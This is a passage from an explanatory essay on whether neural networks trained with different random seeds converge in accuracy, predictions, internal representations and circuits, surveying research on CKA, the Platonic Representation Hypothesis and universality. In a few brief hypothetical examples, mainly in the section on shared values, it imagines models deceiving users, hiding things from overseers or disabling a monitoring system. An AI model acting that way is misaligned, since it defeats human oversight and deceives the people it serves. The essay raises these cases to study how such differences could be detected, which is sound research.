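Summers and Dinneen compared the effects of initialization, data order, rounding and random alterations to the training images. Varying just one of these four sources produced a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.22 to 0.25 points across runs. Varying all four together produced 0.26 points, whereas independent effects would have combined to about 0.47. Similarly, pairs of runs of a small language model disagreed on 17.3 percent of predictions when only the initialization varied and 17.4 percent when every source did.

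Jordan confirmed that training amplifies differences from any source to roughly the same size, but only if it lasts long enough. After 4 passes through the data, varying the initialization alone gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when everything varied. After 64 passes, the standard deviations were 0.158 and 0.160. He also multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and left everything else unchanged. After 128 passes, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14 percent of test images, while networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19 percent.

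Jordan lists two earlier studies in which initialization mattered more than data order and one in which data order mattered more. Training length and learning rate may explain part of the disagreement, since one of the studies that found initialization mattered more used a learning rate below the best value. At least for well-trained image classifiers, fixing the initialization while varying the data order doesn't make the finished networks more alike.

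### When runs part

A difference introduced late in training has less time to grow. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied this by training twin copies of a network in exactly the same way, except for a tiny change to one twin's weights at a chosen moment. They then compared the finished twins in several ways:

- The L² distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of weights, the square root of the summed squared differences.
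- The loss barrier is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the twins. A high barrier means that they have settled in different low regions.
- The researchers repeated both measures after renumbering the units to line the twins up.
- They also compared the twins' internal activity on the same inputs.

Early in training, in the so-called chaotic phase, even a change far smaller than the ordinary randomness of training reliably led the twin networks to different solutions. This sensitivity faded quickly. Pretrained networks reached different solutions only after changes much larger than that randomness.

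Summers and Dinneen seem to have found the opposite. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, and the networks' final accuracy still varied nearly as much as when training differed from the start. But their networks were exposed to different randomness throughout the remaining 450 passes, while Altıntaş and colleagues changed one twin only once. Summers and Dinneen also measured accuracy, and two networks in the same low-loss region could still differ on borderline images. In Jordan's version of the single-change experiment, earlier changes led to more disagreement, which fits Altıntaş and colleagues' result.

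Two AI assistants made from the same base model begin post-training at a point where small disturbances have lost much of their effect, but this doesn't guarantee that they will agree. Jordan further trained two sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google, 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation in underlying accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. The larger model's test accuracy varied by more than 15 points between runs, even though all 1,000 started from the same pretrained weights.

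The design of the network also affects how much the seed matters. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks with 40 seeds per task and used 14 summary statistics of the weights to sort each run into stages. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, all 40 runs of a standard classifier went through the same stages in the same order. When they removed two components that stabilize training, the runs followed different paths. Runs on the slow path took about 7,300 steps on average to reach good accuracy, compared with about 3,500 on the fast path.

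Their networks for modular addition also took different routes through training. Two runs generalized after an average of about 1,800 passes through the data, 34 after about 2,950, and four after about 5,450. A researcher who compared the networks after 3,000 passes would have recorded a large disagreement, even though the slow runs generalized later.

### Measuring disagreement between language models

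A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or word fragment. Two models can therefore favour the same word and still make different predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference. For each possible token, it takes the logarithm of the first model's probability divided by the second's, weights it by the first model's probability, and adds up the results:

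KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · ln(p(s)/q(s))

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and only "mat" and "sofa" can follow. Run A gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and run B gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Both runs give "mat" the higher probability, so comparing only their top choices would show full agreement. If run C gives 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the divergence between A and C is about 0.83.

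The expected per-token divergence is an average over many pieces of text and many pairs of seeds, so it can hide strong disagreement in a few contexts. If runs A and B diverge by 0.09 in each of ten contexts, their average is 0.09. If runs A and C agree exactly in nine contexts but have opposite preferences in the tenth, their average is 0.083, which makes them look slightly more alike than A and B.

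### Converging, separating and converging again

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, applied this measure to models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). They used five seeds per size and 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases.

Until about step 16, the models have learned almost nothing and give every token nearly the same probability, so they largely agree. From step 16 to about step 256, they become much more alike, because they all learn how common each word is and mostly ignore the context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, their predictions diverge sharply as each model starts using context in its own way. After that, they slowly become more alike again.

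The models' predictions move apart while every model is improving. Suppose the correct next word is uncommon, and two models that have learned only word frequencies both give it a probability of 0.01. Later in training, one gives it 0.3 and the other 0.1. Both models now predict the word better, but their predictions differ.

In the last phase, larger models reconverge faster, while the smallest hardly reconverge at all and finish about as far apart as they were before training. That gap is small, because untrained models agree by treating all words alike. Reconvergence begins at about the time the models get better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. Researchers link this ability to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads might also stabilize training, but the only evidence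 is that the two changes coincide.

Agreement also varied between words. Runs converged well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions for rare tokens were less alike at the end of training than at the start. The four phases also appeared in a test of grammar, and the last two appeared in a set of BERT models that have no early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training).

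There is a theoretical reason to expect better models to converge, since two models that perfectly matched the distribution that produced their training text would also match each other. But this applies only to text the distribution produces. It doesn't constrain how the models respond to inputs that never occur there, and in practice it only weakly constrains how they respond to very rare ones. The size trend has also been measured only up to 410 million parameters, so applying it to models thousands of times larger is an extrapolation.

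### Fifty small models and ten larger ones

The models in that study came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a public collection built for this kind of comparison. *PolyPythias* added nine seeds to an existing run at each of five model sizes, for 50 runs in total. The seed controlled both the initialization and how the documents were shuffled and packed into batches. All runs used the same 300-billion-token collection of English text, and 154 checkpoints are available from each.

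Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were less so. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On four-option questions where chance agreement is 25 percent, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. So the reconvergence in next-token probabilities didn't visibly increase agreement on these questions, perhaps because models this small often give several options similar probabilities, and a slight change can switch their answer.

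Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models, seeds 3 and 4, and both had sudden spikes in the loss during training. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3 in their five runs at that size, so their figures may understate how well ordinary 410-million-parameter runs agree. Loss spikes give a developer some warning that a run has gone wrong, but two robots could learn different goals and still have equally smooth loss curves.

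Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained larger models, ten of them with 7 billion parameters each. They kept the data order fixed and varied only the initialization. After 210 billion tokens of training, the ten models had these scores on some common tests:

| Test | Number of questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
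|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |

The spread grows as the number of questions shrinks, as expected if most of it comes from chance on individual questions. On COPA, two points is two questions. The models looked even more alike when Madaan and colleagues scored the probability behind each answer instead of marking it right or wrong. On COPA, this score averaged 0.5376, with a standard deviation of only 0.0008. The overall ability of one 7-billion-parameter run is therefore a good predictor of the next run's. We can't tell from the scores whether the ten models got the same questions right.

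### A bias that varied more than accuracy

The most relevant of these collections for values comes from *The MultiBERTs* (2021), for which Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times, changing the initialization and data order. They then tested the models for gender bias using Winogender, a set of sentences that each mention one of 60 occupations and contain a pronoun. The model has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. A biased model might be more likely to link "she" with a nurse than with a doctor.

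The researchers computed a bias score for each occupation and correlated it with the actual share of women and men in that job in the United States. A correlation of 0 means the system's errors don't follow occupational stereotypes, and one near 1 means they follow them closely. Accuracy on the sentences hardly varied with the pretraining seed (62.6 percent, plus or minus 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

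Some of this variation could have come from the second stage of training. The researchers trained five pronoun-resolution systems from each pretrained model, and these also differed by chance. They therefore averaged the five scores for each pretraining seed. The averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. To estimate the spread if the pretraining seed didn't matter, they repeatedly averaged five scores drawn at random from the whole pool, which gave a standard deviation of 0.05. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, roughly four-fifths of the variance between the seeds' averages came from pretraining.

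As a further check, they trained 25 pronoun systems for each of five pretraining seeds. Seed 0 averaged 0.37 and seed 1 averaged 0.57, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.009). The p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because seed 1 already stood out from the others.

Van der Wal and colleagues also found that bias scores varied widely between their 50 runs, but they attribute this to unreliable tests with too few or poorly written items. Winogender covers only sixty occupations, so a seed that looks biased on it might look ordinary on a different set of sentences, just as Jordan's lucky seeds looked ordinary on new images. Splitting the occupations in half and checking whether the same seeds score high on both halves could test this. Even so, the repeated training makes it hard to dismiss the difference between seeds on these particular sentences as noise.

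The spread also makes attempts to remove bias harder to judge. Sellam and colleagues continued training each model on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". This lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 and barely changed accuracy. But some treated models still had a correlation of 0.4, while the least biased untreated model had a correlation of 0.1. Someone who compared one treated model with one untreated model from a different seed could have concluded that the treatment made the bias worse.

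### Rare inputs and larger models

Most of these measurements use inputs much like the training data, where agreement is easiest to obtain. Sellam and colleagues also trained their models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models with different pretraining seeds agreed on 90 percent of ordinary examples, but on only 82 percent of examples designed to defeat a common shortcut. (Later experiments used the same kind of examples to show that fine-tuned models can apply different rules.)

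An average over ordinary text is even less informative about very rare situations. Suppose two models differ drastically (a KL divergence of 5) in one context in a million and agree perfectly everywhere else. Their average divergence is 0.000005, and a sample of a few thousand tokens would almost certainly not include that context. The rare context could be a request to help conceal a crime or a chance to disable a monitoring system. A developer could not tell from a low average divergence or matching test scores whether two runs would respond to it in the same way.

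No developer appears to have also published a set of repeated pretraining runs at the size of the current flagship models, and the checkpoints of the ten 7-billion-parameter models aren't public. Even if they were, they would be hard to use in a study of values. They scored 25.9 percent on the general-knowledge test MMLU when they had to answer with a letter from A to D, about the same as guessing. They scored 37.5 percent when the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the full answers, so the letter choices understated what the models had learned.

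The forced-choice method for measuring values also has models answer with a letter, and answers from models like these might reflect little besides the format. Madaan and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its letter answers improved suddenly after about 800 billion tokens. Training ten models of that size to that point would take about seven times as much computation as training the original ten.

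## Whether networks come to represent the world alike

To find out whether two networks organize their inputs alike, researchers have to compare the networks' internal activity directly. Networks can give the same answers while organizing their inputs quite differently, or give different answers while organizing them alike, as the two cleaning robots did.

### Comparing networks whose units don't match

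For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers, one per unit. Unit 7 in one network has no particular connection to unit 7 in another, and the two layers may have different numbers of units. Researchers therefore show both networks the same inputs and compare how similar each network's activity is from one input to another. For example, they can check whether each network's activity for a cat is closer to its activity for a dog than to that for a car.

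Suppose three tiny networks, P, Q and R, each encode a picture as a single number:

| Network | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 20 | 11 |

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures whether two networks put the same inputs close together. For each input i, let N_A(i) and N_B(i) be its k nearest neighbours in networks A and B. The overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common over all n inputs:

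overlap = (1/n) · Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

With k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour in P is the dog, the car's is the truck and the apple's is the pear. All six items have the same nearest neighbours in Q, so the overlap between P and Q is 1. In R, only the cat and the dog keep their neighbours, so the overlap between P and R is 2/6, or 0.33.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs, near or far. It starts by subtracting each unit's average over the inputs. For inputs i and j, K(i,j) is then the sum, over all units, of the activity for i times the activity for j. CKA compares the two resulting tables:

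CKA = Σ K_A(i,j)·K_B(i,j) / √(Σ K_A(i,j)² · Σ K_B(i,j)²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and rotating or uniformly enlarging a network's activity doesn't change the score. For networks with only one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the positions, which is 0.25 for P and Q and 0.56 for P and R.

The two measures therefore rank Q and R differently by their similarity to P. Q keeps every pair together but swaps the vehicles with the fruit. R moves only two pictures, which breaks up two of the pairs. Much of the dispute about whether networks converge results from differences of this kind between measures.

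### Networks that differ only by seed

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained a nine-layer image classifier ten times on CIFAR-10, changing only the initial weights. All ten networks had between 84.4 and 85.9 percent accuracy. The researchers then showed each network 1,000 test images and measured the distance between its activity for every pair of images at each layer. To compare two networks, they squared the correlation between the two networks' lists of 499,500 distances.

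The networks' first layers agreed closely, but their last layers shared only 44 percent of the variance in these distances. Training networks on entirely different images of the same categories reduced agreement by a similar amount. In a second design, shared variance fell to 71 percent, and in AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, the lowest shared variance for any layer was 62 percent.

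The networks did arrange the categories similarly. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activity for each of the ten categories and compared the distances between those averages, the shared variance in the last layer was 88 percent. Most of the differences were within categories. Two networks might both place cats near dogs but differ in which cats they place close together. The training task doesn't determine this, since a classifier only has to separate cats from everything else. The similarity between networks was highest after the first pass through the data and fell as accuracy rose.

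The size of the disagreement also depends on how one measures distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, the same last layers shared 74 percent of the variance instead of 44. *Visual perception of liquids* reports much closer agreement in activity, measured with CKA, across 100 training runs of one network design with different initial weights and data orders. Scores were just below 1 in the first layer. The task and the measure both differed from those of Mehrer and colleagues, so the results don't contradict each other.

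Language models show a similar difference between early and late layers. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared the 25 copies of BERT that Sellam and colleagues had trained with different seeds. Ren, Guo and colleagues trained a small network to translate one copy's activity into another's, and required the translation to be reversible so that it could not discard information. The remaining distance was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6 and more than 0.06 in the later layers. Further training on a specific task left the early layers alike and doubled the largest distance, to 0.12. Post-training might also widen differences in the late layers of current assistants, but BERT is far smaller than they are, and the task was much narrower than post-training.

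Ren and colleagues also tested whether one copy could use another's representations. They replaced one copy's last-layer activity with activity translated from another, then let the first copy finish the task. It judged whether one sentence follows from another with 76 percent accuracy, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. Dropping the requirement that the translation be reversible gave a closer match to the target activity in their distance tests, but lowered accuracy to 30 percent. A close geometric match therefore didn't guarantee that the rest of the network could use the translated activity.

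### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Networks trained by the same recipe have an obvious reason to be alike, but Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that even networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". This includes networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this comparison, images and text are the shadows, and the networks are coming to model the world that produced them.

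Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks that differed in design, training objective and data. They grouped the networks by how well they performed on other visual tasks. The strong networks had similar neighbourhoods, while the weak ones varied more.

One study gave image networks pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions, then checked whether pictures that were neighbours in an image network had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of the image networks. Longer, more detailed captions also improved the match.

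The highest overlap was only 0.16, however, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference. Chance doesn't explain an overlap of 0.16, because the expected overlap between unrelated networks is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs, but it is still far from a shared representation of the world. The trend also depended on the measure. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that CKA showed only "a very weak trend".

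Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is training on more tasks, which leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. The second is greater capacity, since larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. The third is a bias toward simple solutions, which would keep large networks from using their extra capacity to build complicated and different ones. All three would apply to separate runs of one training recipe as well as to different recipes.

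They also show how convergence could occur in an idealized world of separate events. Some learning methods give two observations similar representations if they tend to occur together. For such a learner, the inner product of two representations (the sum K(i,j) in CKA, before subtracting averages) approaches the pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

PMI(a,b) = log( P(a,b) / (P(a)·P(b)) )

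If thunder and lightning occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4, or about 1.39. If each event has exactly one picture and one description, the pictures of two events occur together as often as their descriptions do, so an image learner and a text learner approach the same table of inner products.

A photograph can't show everything that a sentence says, and Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore expect agreement only on information that both kinds of data contain. They also exclude special-purpose systems, which can succeed with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Some of the similarity may also come from the researchers, who often aim for human-like systems and build them for the same hardware.

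Philosophers have objected to the word "reality". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that the hypothesis is unclear about what they are converging on. It argues that representations can't converge on the probability distribution of events in the world, because that distribution is not a representation. Even if this objection to the interpretation is right, networks could still be growing more alike.

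### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two ways in which larger networks can score as more alike on similarity measurements without being more alike.

The first concerns width, the number of units in a layer. Two unrelated networks with d units, compared on n inputs, have an expected CKA roughly proportional to d/n, so wider networks look more alike by chance if the number of inputs stays the same. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width.

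The second concerns depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to be larger than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the pairs, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show what scores chance can produce. They then set a threshold c near the top of that range, replace any score below it with zero and rescale the rest:

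calibrated score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.14 to 0.09.

After this correction, similarity largely stopped growing with model size on CKA and other global measures, but it still grew on neighbour overlap. As models got larger, their representations became more alike in which inputs were close together, but not in how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. P and Q in the example would satisfy this hypothesis perfectly.

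This does not necessarily contradict Mehrer and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding that their networks shared the broad arrangement of categories but differed in the details. They measured distances at one network size, while Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement grows with size. Two networks can also have similar neighbours while the distances within a category vary a lot.

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why different networks can have the same neighbourhoods. They suppose that a network encodes each object as a combination of a few attributes, so a lemon might be encoded as yellow, sour and a fruit. If two networks encode the same attributes, objects that share many of them will be neighbours in both. But one network might give colour more weight than the other, which would change the distances. In their experiments, models also agreed more about common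 words than rare ones, as did Fehlauer and colleagues' repeated runs.

However, they dispute the account of width, arguing that it relies on the behaviour of random data, while real representations have much more structure. A wider network has more room to keep its attributes from interfering with each other, so wider networks might really be more alike. This is more of a problem for the explanation than for the correction, because Gröger and colleagues estimate chance by shuffling the networks' actual activity.

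### The argument over global convergence

Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction itself could have removed the trend in CKA. When the score is a maximum over many layers, calibration subtracts the highest score that chance could produce in any of them. This threshold increases with the number of directions in which a network's activity effectively varies. If larger models' activity varies in more directions, calibration subtracts more from their scores, as in the example with thresholds of 0.30 and 0.45.

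Their clearest case is LLaMA-1, a family of language models from Meta. Calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but they could predict this drop from properties of each model on its own, so it gave little evidence about how well the language models matched the image networks. When they chose a middle or final layer in advance and processed the activity as Huh and colleagues had, the trend with language-model size kept its direction after calibration.

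Global convergence is therefore still an open question. Gröger and colleagues' result no longer looks like good evidence against it, but a trend that keeps its direction when measured in a fixed layer could still be small. Neither choice of layer is obviously right. The best match might be in different layers of different models, which is why researchers search across layers.

In a September paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) had questioned the comparison for another reason. They noted that neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are close, while CKA is global and also depends on how close they are. Either distinction could explain why the results differ. They therefore designed a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the single network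 with the smallest possible total length, and then counts how many links two models have in common.

After calibration, agreement on these links generally grew with model size, as agreement on neighbours did. Both kinds of agreement weakened when the distances also had to match. You et al. conclude that models converge on local and global relations between inputs, and much less on exact distances.

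The stricter tests, though, weight each shared link by how closely the distances match, and they penalize even small differences heavily. At the moderate setting, a 1 percent difference reduces the weight to 0.37, and a 10 percent difference reduces it to less than 0.0001. Models could have very similar geometry and still do badly on such a test.

Shi and colleagues also doubt that the tree measure is global, because every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the six-picture example, the trees for P and Q each have five links and share three, all between nearest neighbours: cat to dog, car to truck and apple to pear. In the image and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the links that two trees shared. There were more of the other shared links than chance predicts, but they showed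 no established trend with size.

Neighbour overlap is also sensitive to the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 paper, found that the overlap collapses on larger sets and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that the test becomes harder as the set grows, because ten neighbours are the nearest 1 percent of 1,000 inputs but only 0.01 percent of 100,000. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their tests.

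For a simple linear network, it has been proved that the training procedure determines whether distances agree across repeated runs of one recipe. It has also been proved that two idealized learners with different objectives can agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. Several predictions from these proofs failed on trained networks that didn't meet the proofs' assumptions, so there is still no general theory of which relations separate runs will share.

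### When untrained models are more alike

Usama and Chang (2026) report in *Convergence Without Understanding* that trained language models were less alike than untrained ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if training drove models towards a common picture of the world. They ran models from eight families on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Fourteen models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained versions. Neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435.

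They conclude that similarity comes largely from the shared design of language models and that training makes the models less alike. They also argue that models with similar representations reason differently. The measurements support the conclusion about similarity better than the claim about reasoning.

Their CKA scores aren't corrected for network width. Unrelated activity spread evenly over d directions scores about d/(n + d) on n questions, which is 0.83 for 4,000 directions and 800 questions. Real activity is less evenly spread, which lowers the chance level, and the spread may differ before and after training. The CKA gap could therefore partly reflect a difference in chance levels. Chance can't explain the neighbour result, though, because with five neighbours and 800 questions it would produce an overlap of less than 0.01.

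The untrained models must therefore have had something in common, but it need not have been anything like understanding. The questions came from four tests with different formats and lengths, and even a random network can produce similar activity for similar-looking text. Trained models might group the questions by meaning, which allows more ways of grouping, and so agree less often. Their lower score would then not show that they had learned less in common. The 2019 work that introduced CKA also found the opposite result in image networks, with trained networks more alike than random ones.

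The evidence about reasoning has other weaknesses. Usama and Chang recorded each model's activity at the last word fragment of the question, so they did not observe any reasoning it did while writing its answer. They placed the model's "decision" at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. They found that CKA fell from 0.875 in layers before the decision to 0.274 in layers after it, but they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

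Models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). This pattern was clear in science and popular misconceptions, negligible in common sense and reversed in mathematics. It at least shows that high similarity doesn't guarantee correct answers.

Usama and Chang also trained a classifier to predict from one model's activity whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to another model. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the classifier used changed only 1.5 percent of answers, or 5.5 percent on a larger set of questions. They take this as a sign that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. But the classifier had found so little information that removing it could hardly have changed much.

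### From a shared picture to shared values

Even if two training runs did produce models with exactly the same picture of the world, the models could still prefer different things in it. Imagine two assistants that encode every action with the same two numbers, the money it earns the user and the harm it does to others. One action is encoded as (5, 4) and another as (2, 0). The first assistant subtracts harm from money, so it scores the actions 1 and 2 and chooses the second. The other counts only money, so it scores them 5 and 2 and chooses the first. Their CKA and neighbour overlap are still both 1, because their representations are identical.

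The Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns the statistics of events, so it leaves open the possibility that networks represent the world alike but have different values. Human preferences are part of the world, so a good model of human text should represent what people approve of. Two models could therefore both represent human values accurately without holding them, just as a con artist can know what people value without sharing those values.

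The philosophers of mind Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similar representations can represent different things, because what they represent depends partly on how the rest of the system uses them. For example, two models could have the same pattern of activity for requests that would hurt someone, but one might use it to refuse and the other to decide what to hide from its overseers.

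Shared representations could still make shared values more likely. If two runs start post-training with the same features, the easiest way to fit the feedback may be the same in both. Yang and Park's experiment gives this some support, since copying a good network's internal activity helped a poor one handle new cases better. But the experiment tested a geometric skill, and goals may not work the same way.

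The comparisons so far are also poorly suited to finding differences in values. Many use photographs, captions or exam questions, which don't require a model to choose between outcomes it might care about. Huh and colleagues' example of something a picture can't convey is a statement of values, a belief in free speech. Networks that differ only by seed diverge most in their later layers, which are closer to the output.

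Researchers could test whether these measures detect values by training some copies of a model to have one set of preferences and other copies to have the opposite set, then comparing their late layers as they face the same choices. If copies with opposite preferences scored as high as copies with the same preferences, a high score between two ordinary training runs would not be evidence that they share values. If copies with opposite preferences scored lower, the method might be able to detect differences that don't show in the models' answers.

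## Whether separate runs build the same features and circuits

Similarity scores such as CKA compare whole layers with a single number, so they can't show whether two networks contain the same parts, such as a unit that responds to dog faces or a pair of components that continues repeated phrases. The universality hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar tasks form the same features and circuits.

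The hypothesis has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the same features and circuits appear in every network. Olah and colleagues (2020, quoted in Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, 2025) wrote that researchers could then compile "a kind of 'periodic table of visual features'" and look for its entries in each new model. In the weak form, networks draw on a common family of solutions, but the ones a network uses vary from run to run. If the strong form were true, a safety researcher who had found a circuit for deceiving users in one model would know exactly what to look for in the next. If only the weak form were true, the researcher would know what kind of circuit to look for but would still have to search every model.

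### Matching units one by one

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design from different initial weights. They showed the networks the same pictures and paired units from different networks whose activity correlated most strongly. Some units had a close match in the other networks, but others had none.

Many of the unmatched units had counterparts spread across several units in the other network. Suppose network A has two units whose activities, a and b, are uncorrelated and vary equally, while network B has units with activities a + b and a − b. A's first unit has a correlation of only about 0.71 with each of B's units, so neither is a perfect match. But averaging B's two activities gives exactly a. The networks contain the same information and divide it between their units differently. Li and colleagues concluded that small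 groups of units often represent the same information in different networks, even when the individual units don't match.

Matching single units works even less well in language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared how units in five GPT-2 models, trained from different seeds, responded to 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5 percent of units consistently responded to the same inputs across the models. These units usually had a clear interpretation, and some had identifiable jobs, such as making the model more or less certain about the next word. The rest could be idiosyncratic, or they could be like the units in network B.

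### Addition on a clock face

These possibilities are easier to tell apart on a task small enough for researchers to work out a network's whole algorithm. The standard choice is modular addition, for example 8 + 9 = 5 on a twelve-hour clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on this task can solve it in two ways, both of which place the numbers around a circle.

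In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds angles. On a twelve-hour dial, each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 8 and 9 means adding 240 and 270 degrees. The sum is 510 degrees, or one full turn plus 150 degrees, which is the position of 5. The network adds the angles by multiplying their coordinates, using the formula cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β and its counterpart for sines.

In the "pizza" algorithm, the network instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the dial. The midpoints of 8 and 9 and of 7 and 10, pairs that both add up to 5 on a clock, lie in the direction the hour hand points at half past eight. The midpoints of 2 and 3 and of 1 and 4 lie in the opposite direction, at half past two. All the pairs that add up to 5 therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. The algorithm is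 named for the slices these lines cut the dial into.

The pizza algorithm fails for numbers opposite each other on the dial, such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The networks in the experiment worked with 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still gave a weak signal. The networks compensated by using several circles that space the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

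This weakness also helps researchers tell the algorithms apart. For numbers a and b, let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers. Each algorithm gives every candidate answer c a score, and the network picks the highest:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock algorithm always gives the correct answer a score of 1. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 8 + 9, 0.71 for 1 + 4 and 0 for 2 + 8, so the network's confidence depends on how far apart the inputs are.

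Networks with ordinary attention (the mechanism a language model uses to combine information from different positions) tended towards the clock algorithm, while those whose attention the researchers had fixed to be uniform tended towards the pizza algorithm. Small changes to the settings or the initialization could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used both at once.

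Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the test from modular addition to other groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set, such as all the ways of shuffling five cards. Any finite group's operations can be written as matrices, and there is a fixed list of basic ways to do it. For modular addition, each basic way essentially places the numbers around a circle with a different spacing. The paper argued that networks always built their solutions from this list, but that which items a network used, and in what order it learned them, was arbitrary. It called this mixed evidence for universality. The result fits the weak form of universality but contradicts the strong one.

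### Attempts to unify the algorithms

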